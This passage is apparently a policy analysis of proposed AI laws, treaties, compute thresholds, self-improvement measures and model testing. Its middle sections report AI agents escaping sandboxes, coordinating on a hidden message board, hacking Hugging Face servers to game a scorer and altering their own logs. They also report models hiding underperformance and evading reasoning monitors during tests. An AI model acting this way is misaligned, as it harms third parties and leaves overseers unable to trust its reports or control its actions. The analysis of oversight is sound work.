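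The sponsors have described the main ban in two ways. Their early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their 23 September press release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". A model that equals professionals at mathematics, programming and writing might meet only the earlier description.

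The bill would also ban systems that show any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that today's models already qualify. The objection is stronger for some characteristics than for others.

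| Trait | Do present systems have it? |
|---|---|
| Capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development | Yes, by the sponsors' own account: they say models "can automate research to build smarter AI" |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | Yes, also by the sponsors' account |
| "Uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Depends on how much help counts |
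| Deceiving humans | Yes, if hidden underperformance like GPT-6 Astra's counts |
| Modifying its own functions | Depends on whether, for example, an agent that edits its own instructions counts |

Reason is right about the first two. The sponsors could reply that they meant the bill to cover current systems, since they want to pause advanced development anyway. But a ban on possession goes much further than a pause. A company whose model had a listed trait would have to remove the ability or withdraw the model, even if it never trained another. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the sponsors need to show which systems it would cover.

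The vagueness matters more because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer can't easily tell whether a model that speeds up research by 30% "greatly" accelerates it. For most of these traits, Congress could fix this by naming a test and a score, as it could have done for the cyber ranges discussed earlier.

In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement and might attract Republican votes. That bill would need to define the term, which according to Reason appears once in the longer bill, with no explanation.

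### Waiting before a model helps build the next

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a delay instead of a ban. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to Common Dreams (2026), the speed limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.

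To illustrate the effect of the wait, suppose that building a model takes 120 days without AI help and that each new model doubles the speed of research. Model 1 is ready on day 0. During each waiting period, the developer uses the best model whose own wait has ended.

| Model finished | No speed-up from AI | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | Day 120 | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 105 |
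| Model 3 | Day 240 | Day 90 | Day 150 | Day 165 |
| Model 4 | Day 360 | Day 105 | Day 180 | Day 210 |
| Model 5 | Day 480 | Day 113 | Day 210 | Day 240 |

The wait removes much of the acceleration at first. With a 90-day wait, model 2 arrives only 15 days sooner than it would without AI help. But the models that have completed the wait also improve, so the gaps between new models shrink from 105 days to 30. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI made a similar criticism, telling TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". To prevent that, a law would have to lengthen the wait as models improved or cap the rate of progress directly. The draft SAFE AI Act would permit such a cap.

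A waiting period also ends on a fixed date, whatever the developer has learned by then. Amodei's outline addresses this by separately requiring companies to meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further, and by letting the government block models it judges unsafe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that this would work, because nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a model could become. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Their objection applies to any threshold that relies on tests, but much less to a plain delay, which gives people time to find problems that the tests missed.

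Amodei said that Anthropic had already delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A voluntary delay shows that a leading company can withstand one, but the company can end it whenever it likes. Bullock of LawAI agreed with much of the essay but questioned whether Anthropic would lobby for its proposals, since the only federal bill the company had promoted was the weak October draft.

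Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, suggested another rule in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The company with the top-ranked model could not use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard thought this would keep the frontier from advancing and prevent a dangerous imbalance of power. It would help with the imbalance. However, the second-ranked company could use the best model to overtake the first, which could then use the new leader's model to overtake it in turn, so the frontier would still move. (Howard does not actually want to slow self-improvement. The post was a challenge to Anthropic, which did.)

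### Prohibition lines in proposed treaties

Most treaty proposals limit training compute, which avoids the problem of defining self-improvement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests for dangerous capabilities can't detect dangers nobody has thought of, but a compute limit can stop a training run before they appear.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them set a threshold above which training would be illegal: the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aaron Scher and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The other four concentrate on verification and do not specify a threshold.

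| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licence or monitoring required above | Fastest permitted computing cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | None given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

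Koopmanschap and Barten don't explain why the limits differ by a factor of 1,000. The most likely reason is that the proposals would stop development at different points. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024, so a limit of 10^24 would ban companies from repeating training runs that have already been completed. A limit of 10^27 is about twice the estimate for Grok-3, the largest known run of early 2025, and would have left developers some room to continue.

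The lower limit also leaves a margin for better algorithms. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, the factor of 1,000 between the two limits would equal a little over six years of progress. A limit of 10^24 therefore suits people who think dangerous systems could soon take far less compute, while 10^27 suits people who want to keep most of today's industry legal.

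Limits on speed can matter more than limits on total compute. A cluster running at Aguirre's maximum of 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^27 operations in 116 days. At Miotti and colleagues' maximum of 10^19 per second, reaching that total would take more than three years, so few developers would get near the limit on total compute.

A low limit is also much harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips or the equivalent, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. The next table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to exceed each limit at 40% utilisation, as used earlier for Llama-sized training.

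| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Someone with a single container could break the strictest limit within a year. Breaking the loosest limit within a year would take a cluster of almost 100,000 chips. A cluster that size is difficult to hide, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a determined owner could do it. They estimate that on the order of a million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have no traceable owner. They are more optimistic about new chips, because so few companies can make them that inspectors could follow each one from the factory.

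A treaty that sets its limit at 10^24 would need strict control of chips before it could work, while one that sets it at 10^27 could start sooner. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect that any limit will have to fall as algorithms improve, so a treaty that starts at 10^27 would eventually need strict control of chips too.

### How to measure self-improvement

Compute limits don't track how much AI research is done by AI, so a rule aimed at self-improvement needs another measure. Companies have published several.

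| Measure | Reported figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 80% at Anthropic in 2026 | Writing code is only part of research |
| Code produced per engineer | 8 times as much at Anthropic as two years earlier | More code need not mean more progress |
| Share of research done with only general human direction | 26% at Anthropic in August 2026, up from 1% in March | The company decides how to divide and count the work |
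| Share of code changes that a person steers or contributes to | About 88% at Google DeepMind in October 2026 | A person can contribute very little |
| Rate of improvement in capability | At Anthropic, about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 | The change becomes visible only after some months |

The first two figures come from CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, and the third from the paper by Hinton and colleagues. All three are poor measures of research speed. For example, researchers might spend 30% of their time writing code and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for chips and interpreting results. If AI wrote all the code and did it ten times faster, the same project would take 73% of the time it took before (70% + 3%), so research would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

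The rate of improvement is closer to what a regulator wants to know. METR estimated it and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. But the estimate concerned well-specified tasks, and separating the effect of AI from that of more chips and staff requires access to the company's records. By the time a doubling shows up in the data, the developer may already be working with the next model.

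People can read one company's evidence in opposite ways, as with Google. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. On 29 November, *The News International* published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

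Other Google leaders had already said similar things. According to therandomarchivist's personal newsletter, *2027*, co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases.

These statements may not contradict each other. Kavukcuoglu used the term for AI that helps build its successors, which can happen while people still steer 88% of the changes. AI could also have contributed to progress even if the index held steady. If progress would otherwise have slowed by a third because the easy ideas were used up, AI that made research 1.5 times as productive would have kept it on trend. The situation may also have changed between October and late November.

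Even so, a regulator who banned "greatly accelerated" research could clear Google based on the October report but halt its work based on the November interview. Google would have a reason to stress the steady index to regulators and the gains to investors. A rule that required a person to steer every change would produce a clearer result, since about 12% of changes would break it, but Google could comply by having engineers make token contributions.

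Better evidence would come from giving similar research projects to teams with the newest model and teams with an older one, then comparing the results. Evaluators embedded in the company could choose the projects. Hinton and his co-authors want companies to report the share of research they have automated, the pace of progress, how they divide research spending and how much they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. The last item bears most directly on control, because an AI that decides what to train next, even if it writes no code, is more worrying than one that writes 90% of the code for an experiment people chose.

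### Whether to stop, slow down or carry on

Supporters of a ban argue that companies have had their chance to set limits for themselves. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes earlier promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if they could not make their technology safe, and contends that neither company has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. Companies have an excuse, because a rival gains if they stop alone. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said stopping unilaterally "wouldn’t actually help anyone". A law that bound every American developer would remove that excuse within the United States.

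The ban's supporters can also point out that a mistake may be irreversible. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicts very rapid progress and a possible takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. He wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, as Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. If there is even a modest chance he is right, a delay of a year or two would do little harm by comparison. But this is a stronger argument for stopping the most advanced training than for outlawing every system with any of six loosely worded traits.

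Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He expects AI to bring great advances in medicine and science, believes that companies can build it safely, and doesn't want authoritarian states to get there first. Pacing would keep most of those benefits while giving safety research more time, and it would do less damage than a ban if the danger turned out to be small. A government could also introduce a 60-day wait without first negotiating a treaty. In his commentary on Amodei's essay, Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined it, since the argument about authoritarian states would then no longer apply.

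President Trump rejects limits of either kind. He told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would encourage the technology, "not rein it in". Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* relays the argument that a ban would be "unilateral disarmament" and would be impossible to enforce because superintelligence is a form of knowledge rather than a single product.

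The fear of losing the lead has some basis. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability this year. In the invented example, a rival with no waiting period would finish model 5 between 97 and 127 days before a developer that had one, which would use up most or all of such a lead. But the example assumes that the rival has equally good models and enough chips to exploit them. Amodei and Mowshowitz think the American lead leaves room for precautions, and Amodei wants tighter export controls to protect that lead.

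Governments could enforce a stop on at least some AI development, because the largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. Enforcement is weakest against small clusters and against research that a company does with models it already has. Anthropic accepted in June that a global slowdown would work only if all the leading labs took part and could prove that they had slowed. It named missile treaties as a loose model. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he doubted the company really wanted to slow down. The company's motives matter less if proof of a slowdown comes from inspectors and chip records that rivals can check.

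## When to test, who tests, and how much margin to leave

A well-chosen threshold still fails if the test comes too late or gives the wrong score, and whoever runs the test may want a particular result. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026, before most proposed rules would have applied.

### An attack that began inside a test

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models whose agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). Many sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could install software through an internal server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent used this server on 12 May to leave a note for other agents. On 26 May, an agent got the server to send a request to the internet. An OpenAI team noticed such behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a security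 incident on 5 July didn't know that the agents had built a message board.

OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted its cybersecurity tests, including ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and on 11 July they began running commands on Hugging Face's systems. They eventually ran code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

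Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a day later.

The model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026), so a rule limited to released systems would not have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was a commercial model. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that the administration had approved its broad launch by 8 July. But OpenAI was testing it without the safeguards that customers get, to measure its maximum capability. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal setup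 can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. A check on the finished product would therefore have examined a much safer system than the one running inside the company.

| When the check takes place | What testers can examine | What they could have found in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned compute, sandbox security, results from earlier models | Perhaps the flaws in the internal server |
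| During training | Partly trained versions and records of what they did | Messages between agents from 12 May, internet access from 26 May |
| Before internal use or a risky test | The trained model and the safeguards around it | No monitoring of the agents' reasoning during ExploitGym |
| Before release | The product with its filters | Nothing about the main model, which OpenAI did not plan to release |
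| After an update | Changes since the last check | Nothing, for the same reason |

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident.

Requiring government approval for every internal experiment would be a mistake. The attack happened during a safety evaluation, and companies need to run some evaluations with safeguards off to find out what a model can do. A regulator could instead require containment and monitoring once a model reaches a certain capability, whether or not anyone plans to release it. Under a rule of this kind, OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe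 alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But OpenAI decides for itself which models the rule covers.

US policy still focuses on release. President Trump's June order on advanced AI gives the government a review period but sets no binding limits on development (AI Central, *Free to Build*, 2026). In August, officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The resulting framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents that occur before release (Axios, *Scoop*, 9 September 2026), while the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The gap matters beyond OpenAI because Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

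On 16 October, three US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that companies should assess the risks before starting a training run or a test, and use external auditors. The agencies define an incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. The internet access in May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, would arguably have qualified.

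Checks also have to continue after release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding expire when those conditions change. For example, a developer that gave a tested model new tools would need a new test even if the weights were the same.

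### How much a score can prove

Suppose a regulator requires safeguards for any model that can solve 40% of a certain type of hacking task. Testers give a model 40 of these tasks, and it solves 12, or 30%. Those tasks are only a sample, and the model might have done better on another 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%, so the test doesn't rule out a true success rate of 40% or more.

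If the model solved 120 of 400 tasks, the score would still be 30%, but the interval would run from about 26% to 35%, so the testers could rule out 40%. With a score of 30%, they would need a little over 90 tasks to rule out 40%.

The regulator could also keep the small test and set a warning line below the real threshold. For a threshold L and a test with n tasks, a score rules out L if it is below:

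L − 1.96 × √(L × (1 − L) / n)

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With L = 0.40 and n = 40, the result is 0.248, so a model passes if it solves 9 tasks or fewer and triggers the safeguards if it solves 10 or more. The next table shows the downside of this margin.

| Test | Score that triggers safeguards | Chance of missing a model with a true rate of 40% | Chance of flagging a model with a true rate of 25% |
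|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, no margin | 16 (40%) | 44% | 3% |
| 40 tasks, with margin | 10 (25%) | 2% | 56% |
| 400 tasks, with margin | 141 (35%) | 2% | Almost zero |

Without a margin, the small test misses almost half of models exactly at the threshold. The warning line fixes this but flags more than half of models well below the threshold. The larger test avoids both problems, so a developer that finds the margin too strict has a reason to pay for more tasks.

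The extra tasks have to differ from one another. If 20 of the 40 involve the same software flaw, the test provides less information than the formula assumes.

### Errors that a larger test can't fix

A confidence interval accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from which tasks were sampled. If testers use poor instructions, too little computing power or the wrong tools, they will underestimate the model on every task, and adding more tasks will make the wrong answer look more certain. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation, and a threshold means little unless the law says how much elicitation testers must attempt.

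Test results depend partly on how many attempts the model gets. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 66% chance of solving it at least once in three (1 − 0.7³). A regulator should therefore specify the number of attempts, the computing budget and the tools, and base them on the resources a serious attacker could have.

Testers can also underestimate agents by studying them one at a time. In the Hugging Face attack, agents that were supposed to work separately shared discoveries and continued each other's work. OpenAI concluded that this increased their capabilities well beyond what any single agent might have achieved. METR and the research group Redwood Research, which investigated the attack, counted 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

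Models can also improve after a test without any change to their weights, because developers build better tools for them. If the regulator expects such tools to add 10 percentage points before the next test, a model must be below 30% today to stay below 40%. It would then be allowed to solve at most 102 of 400 tasks (about 25%), or 6 of 40 (15%). Sampling error accounts for most of the allowance in the smaller test, so adding a margin for better tools soon becomes impractical unless the test is large.

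A harder problem is that a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If such a model held back during a test, as GPT-6 Astra did on some safety research, it could score below a capability threshold that its real abilities exceed.

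For example, a model that could solve 50% of the tasks but deliberately failed two-fifths of those would score 30%. On 400 tasks, the interval would again run from 26% to 35%, so the testers would be confident in an estimate well below the model's true ability.

The agents in the ExploitGym test reasoned a great deal about how OpenAI would score them. They had quickly found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks as intended. According to METR and Redwood, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers. Some of the agents altered the logs of their own actions. The attack didn't raise their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent found the answer.

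Besides using the disguised tests and matched tasks described earlier, testers can keep their records where the model can't reach them and train a copy of the model to perform as well as possible on the tested skill. None of these steps guarantees an accurate score. If there are strong signs that the model recognized the test, a regulator should treat a low score as inconclusive and rely more on containment.

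### Companies and outside evaluators

A company's own staff know the model best and can start testing before anyone else, but their employer loses money if the model fails. They can also miss problems without bad intent, as when early warnings at OpenAI didn't reach the leaders who needed them. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, given how this has turned out in other industries.

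Paying an outside evaluator only partly solves the problem. An evaluator that depends on the company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, and a company can shop around for a favourable one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties, use standard contract terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want the field to explore ways of paying auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies.

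They distinguish four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The two upper levels aren't yet feasible. A regulator that required only "an independent audit" would therefore probably get the lowest level.

For the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts and let them speak to staff. The resulting 91-page report covers the agents' motives in much more detail than OpenAI's first statement, which said the agents were after the test solutions. But OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July. That excluded the warning signs in May, which matter most for judging the company's management.

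Embedded evaluators can follow a model throughout its development. Amodei proposed that leading companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar commitment, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get such access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights.

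OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

If evaluators had worked inside OpenAI in May and their scope had included training, they might have seen the first messages between agents. But the agreements are voluntary, so an evaluator may fear losing access if it writes a harsh report. METR was present at both companies, which also suggests that few organisations have the necessary skills. A law could reduce the pressure on evaluators by guaranteeing access and allowing redactions only for specific reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or withholding instructions for an attack. It should also let evaluators warn the regulator immediately, even if publication has to wait.

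The Trump administration is also encouraging companies to hire auditors. On 3 December, officials met six companies that had signed its AI accord, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor could start work within weeks, much sooner than under a new law. But if the companies choose and pay the auditors, the conflict of interest remains.

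### Review by the government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

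Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a mandatory alternative, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. The table compares the order with MeriTalk's description of the bill.

| | June 2026 order | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | In effect, but voluntary | A bill in committee, mandatory if passed |
| Models covered | Those that the NSA director designates using a classified cyber test | "Covered foundation models", under rules from the Commerce Department |
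| Dangers examined | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| Time allowed | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension |
| Review after changes | Not mentioned | Required after substantial modification |
| Effect of a bad result | No licensing power | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |

The order leaves developers unsure whether it covers their models. The threshold is classified, and officials share it only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework for carrying out the order was still unpublished in mid-October. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either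 term. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that this has left much of the industry uncertain.

Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on them. But officials can still publish the rule for who must take the test, so that developers can work out in advance whether to plan for a review. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests combining a public compute or capability screen with classified tests.

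Secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. A president who could approve models in secret could favour one company over another. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the voluntary system already works like licensing. It points to the export controls on Anthropic's models in June and to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first released only to a small group at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default". A mandatory law with published criteria and a right of appeal would at least give a rejected company a way to challenge the decision.

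The NSA has expertise in cyberattacks and staff cleared to know what hostile governments can do. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The federation would add assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities, take no money from the developers and often work with the agencies involved. The federation accepts that this would take more time and resources, but the proposal deals well with the main weakness of each side, since private evaluators often lack clearances and the NSA lacks independent checks.

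Delay is the main drawback of any review before release. An earlier draft of the June order allowed 90 days, which *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* says is longer than a product cycle. If a developer releases a new version every 60 days, a 30-day review takes up half that time, and a review with the full extension takes up all of it. Customers may have to wait for security improvements as well as new abilities.

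The American AI Security Act allows developers to release a model if the government misses its review deadline. This protects them from indefinite delay, but it also makes safety depend on staffing. If ten developers each submit four versions a year and the NSA has three teams that each need 30 days per review, the teams can complete about 36 of the 40 reviews, and the other four models could be released unexamined. A better rule would extend the deadline for models that show signs of danger in a quick first test and allow the release of the rest.

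Neither the order nor the bill would clearly have covered OpenAI's research prototype, because both tie the timing of review to release or deployment. The bill might cover such a model if its rules counted internal use as deployment. House members responded more directly to the attack with an AI Kill Switch bill. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on it in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

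### Checking reported compute

A compute threshold also depends on measurement, and regulators mostly rely on what companies report. Ansari (2026) finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to verify how much compute a developer used or whether it disclosed every relevant training run.

Cloud companies' billing records already hold much of the evidence. The training run in the earlier example used 16,000 H100 chips for 70 days. The records would show about 27 million chip-hours, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the developer had reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, the run should have taken only about 15 days on the same chips.

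Electricity records provide a second check. At roughly 10 megawatts for every 10,000 chips, the full run would use about 27 gigawatt-hours, while the reported run would use less than 6. A gap that large would be hard to explain. But a developer that underreported its compute by 20% could blame the discrepancy on utilisation, which outsiders can't determine from a power bill.

Neither kind of record proves what the chips were doing. A data centre that serves customers or simulates the climate can use as much electricity as one that trains a model. Ansari describes software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signals. Researchers haven't systematically tested it against developers who try to disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a developer spreads training across several providers. Even without disguise, false alarms could be common.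 If 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs were training runs and the software classified 95% of each group correctly, it would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs.

Cloud records also leave out companies that own their data centres, which include some of the largest developers. Inspectors would need access to these companies' internal logs and chip inventories. If the law also counted work done after the main training run, they would need records of that too. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026 text) includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the compute total.

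Chips could eventually measure the compute used. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's basic software can tamper with them. No working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop one and another 4 years to get it into enough chips, so a project that started now would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

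Regulators can enforce a domestic threshold even with imperfect meters. A company that submits false figures also has to make its invoices, its electricity bills and what its staff say match them, and auditors can compare all three. This is probably enough to catch a developer that hides most of a large run. A treaty between rival governments needs stronger proof, because a government that wants to cheat may control the power company and the auditors as well as the data centre.

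## Combining compute, company size and capability in one rule

Most recent laws and bills combine two or more measures because each has a weakness. Compute thresholds miss efficient models, company size doesn't measure what a model can do, and capability tests come late and cost money. The way a rule combines the measures can change its reach as much as the thresholds do. A rule that joins them with "and" applies only when every condition is met, which spares small firms but leaves gaps. Joining them with "or" closes those gaps but brings in more harmless models, because meeting one condition is enough.

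### What "and" and "or" do

In the earlier example of 100 hypothetical models, 5 are dangerous. Developers trained 15 of the 100 above the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, including 4 of the dangerous ones. Companies with over $500 million in revenue made 9 of those 15, including 3 dangerous ones, and another 20 models below the threshold, all harmless. A start-up made the fifth dangerous model, also below the threshold. A quick test would flag 6 of the 85 models below the threshold, including the start-up's.

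| Rule | Models covered | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 15 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Compute and revenue | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Compute or revenue | 35 | 4 | 31 | 1 |
| Compute or test result | 21 | 5 | 16 | 0 |

Adding "and revenue" to the rule exempts five harmless models but misses a second dangerous one. Adding "or revenue" covers 20 more harmless models and no more dangerous ones, while adding "or test result" covers only five more harmless models and also the start-up's model. An "or" is therefore worth the extra work only if the second measure is related to danger. The drawback of using the quick test is that someone has to run it on all 85 smaller models.

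A rule can also use both "and" and "or", and then the way the conditions are grouped affects who is covered. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If the spending condition stood alone, a car maker that spent that much on self-driving software would be covered even if it had never trained a large general-purpose model.

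### The case for regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers instead of particular models or uses. The law could apply to a company once its total yearly spending on AI research or on computing power passes a set amount. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

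They argue partly that a model is the wrong unit to regulate. A powerful system may combine several models with other software, and its abilities also depend on how much compute it runs on. For example, a system built from three models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would contain no model above the EU's threshold. Training compute also goes out of date as an indicator. Critics of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, complained that cheaper computing would eventually push ordinary models past its threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

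Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the handling of secret algorithms and the risk that an employee sabotages the company's safety systems. American law has long regulated banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too quickly for rules about each one.

OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face supports the argument for regulating companies. A rule for companies could cover the unreleased prototype, the badly secured server and the missed warnings without anyone having to decide which model was above a threshold.

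The argument is weaker for dangerous models from outside the few large firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based regulation shouldn't be the only kind. They also don't say which duties it should impose, so a company above their trigger might only have to publish its safety procedures, or it might need permission for each release.

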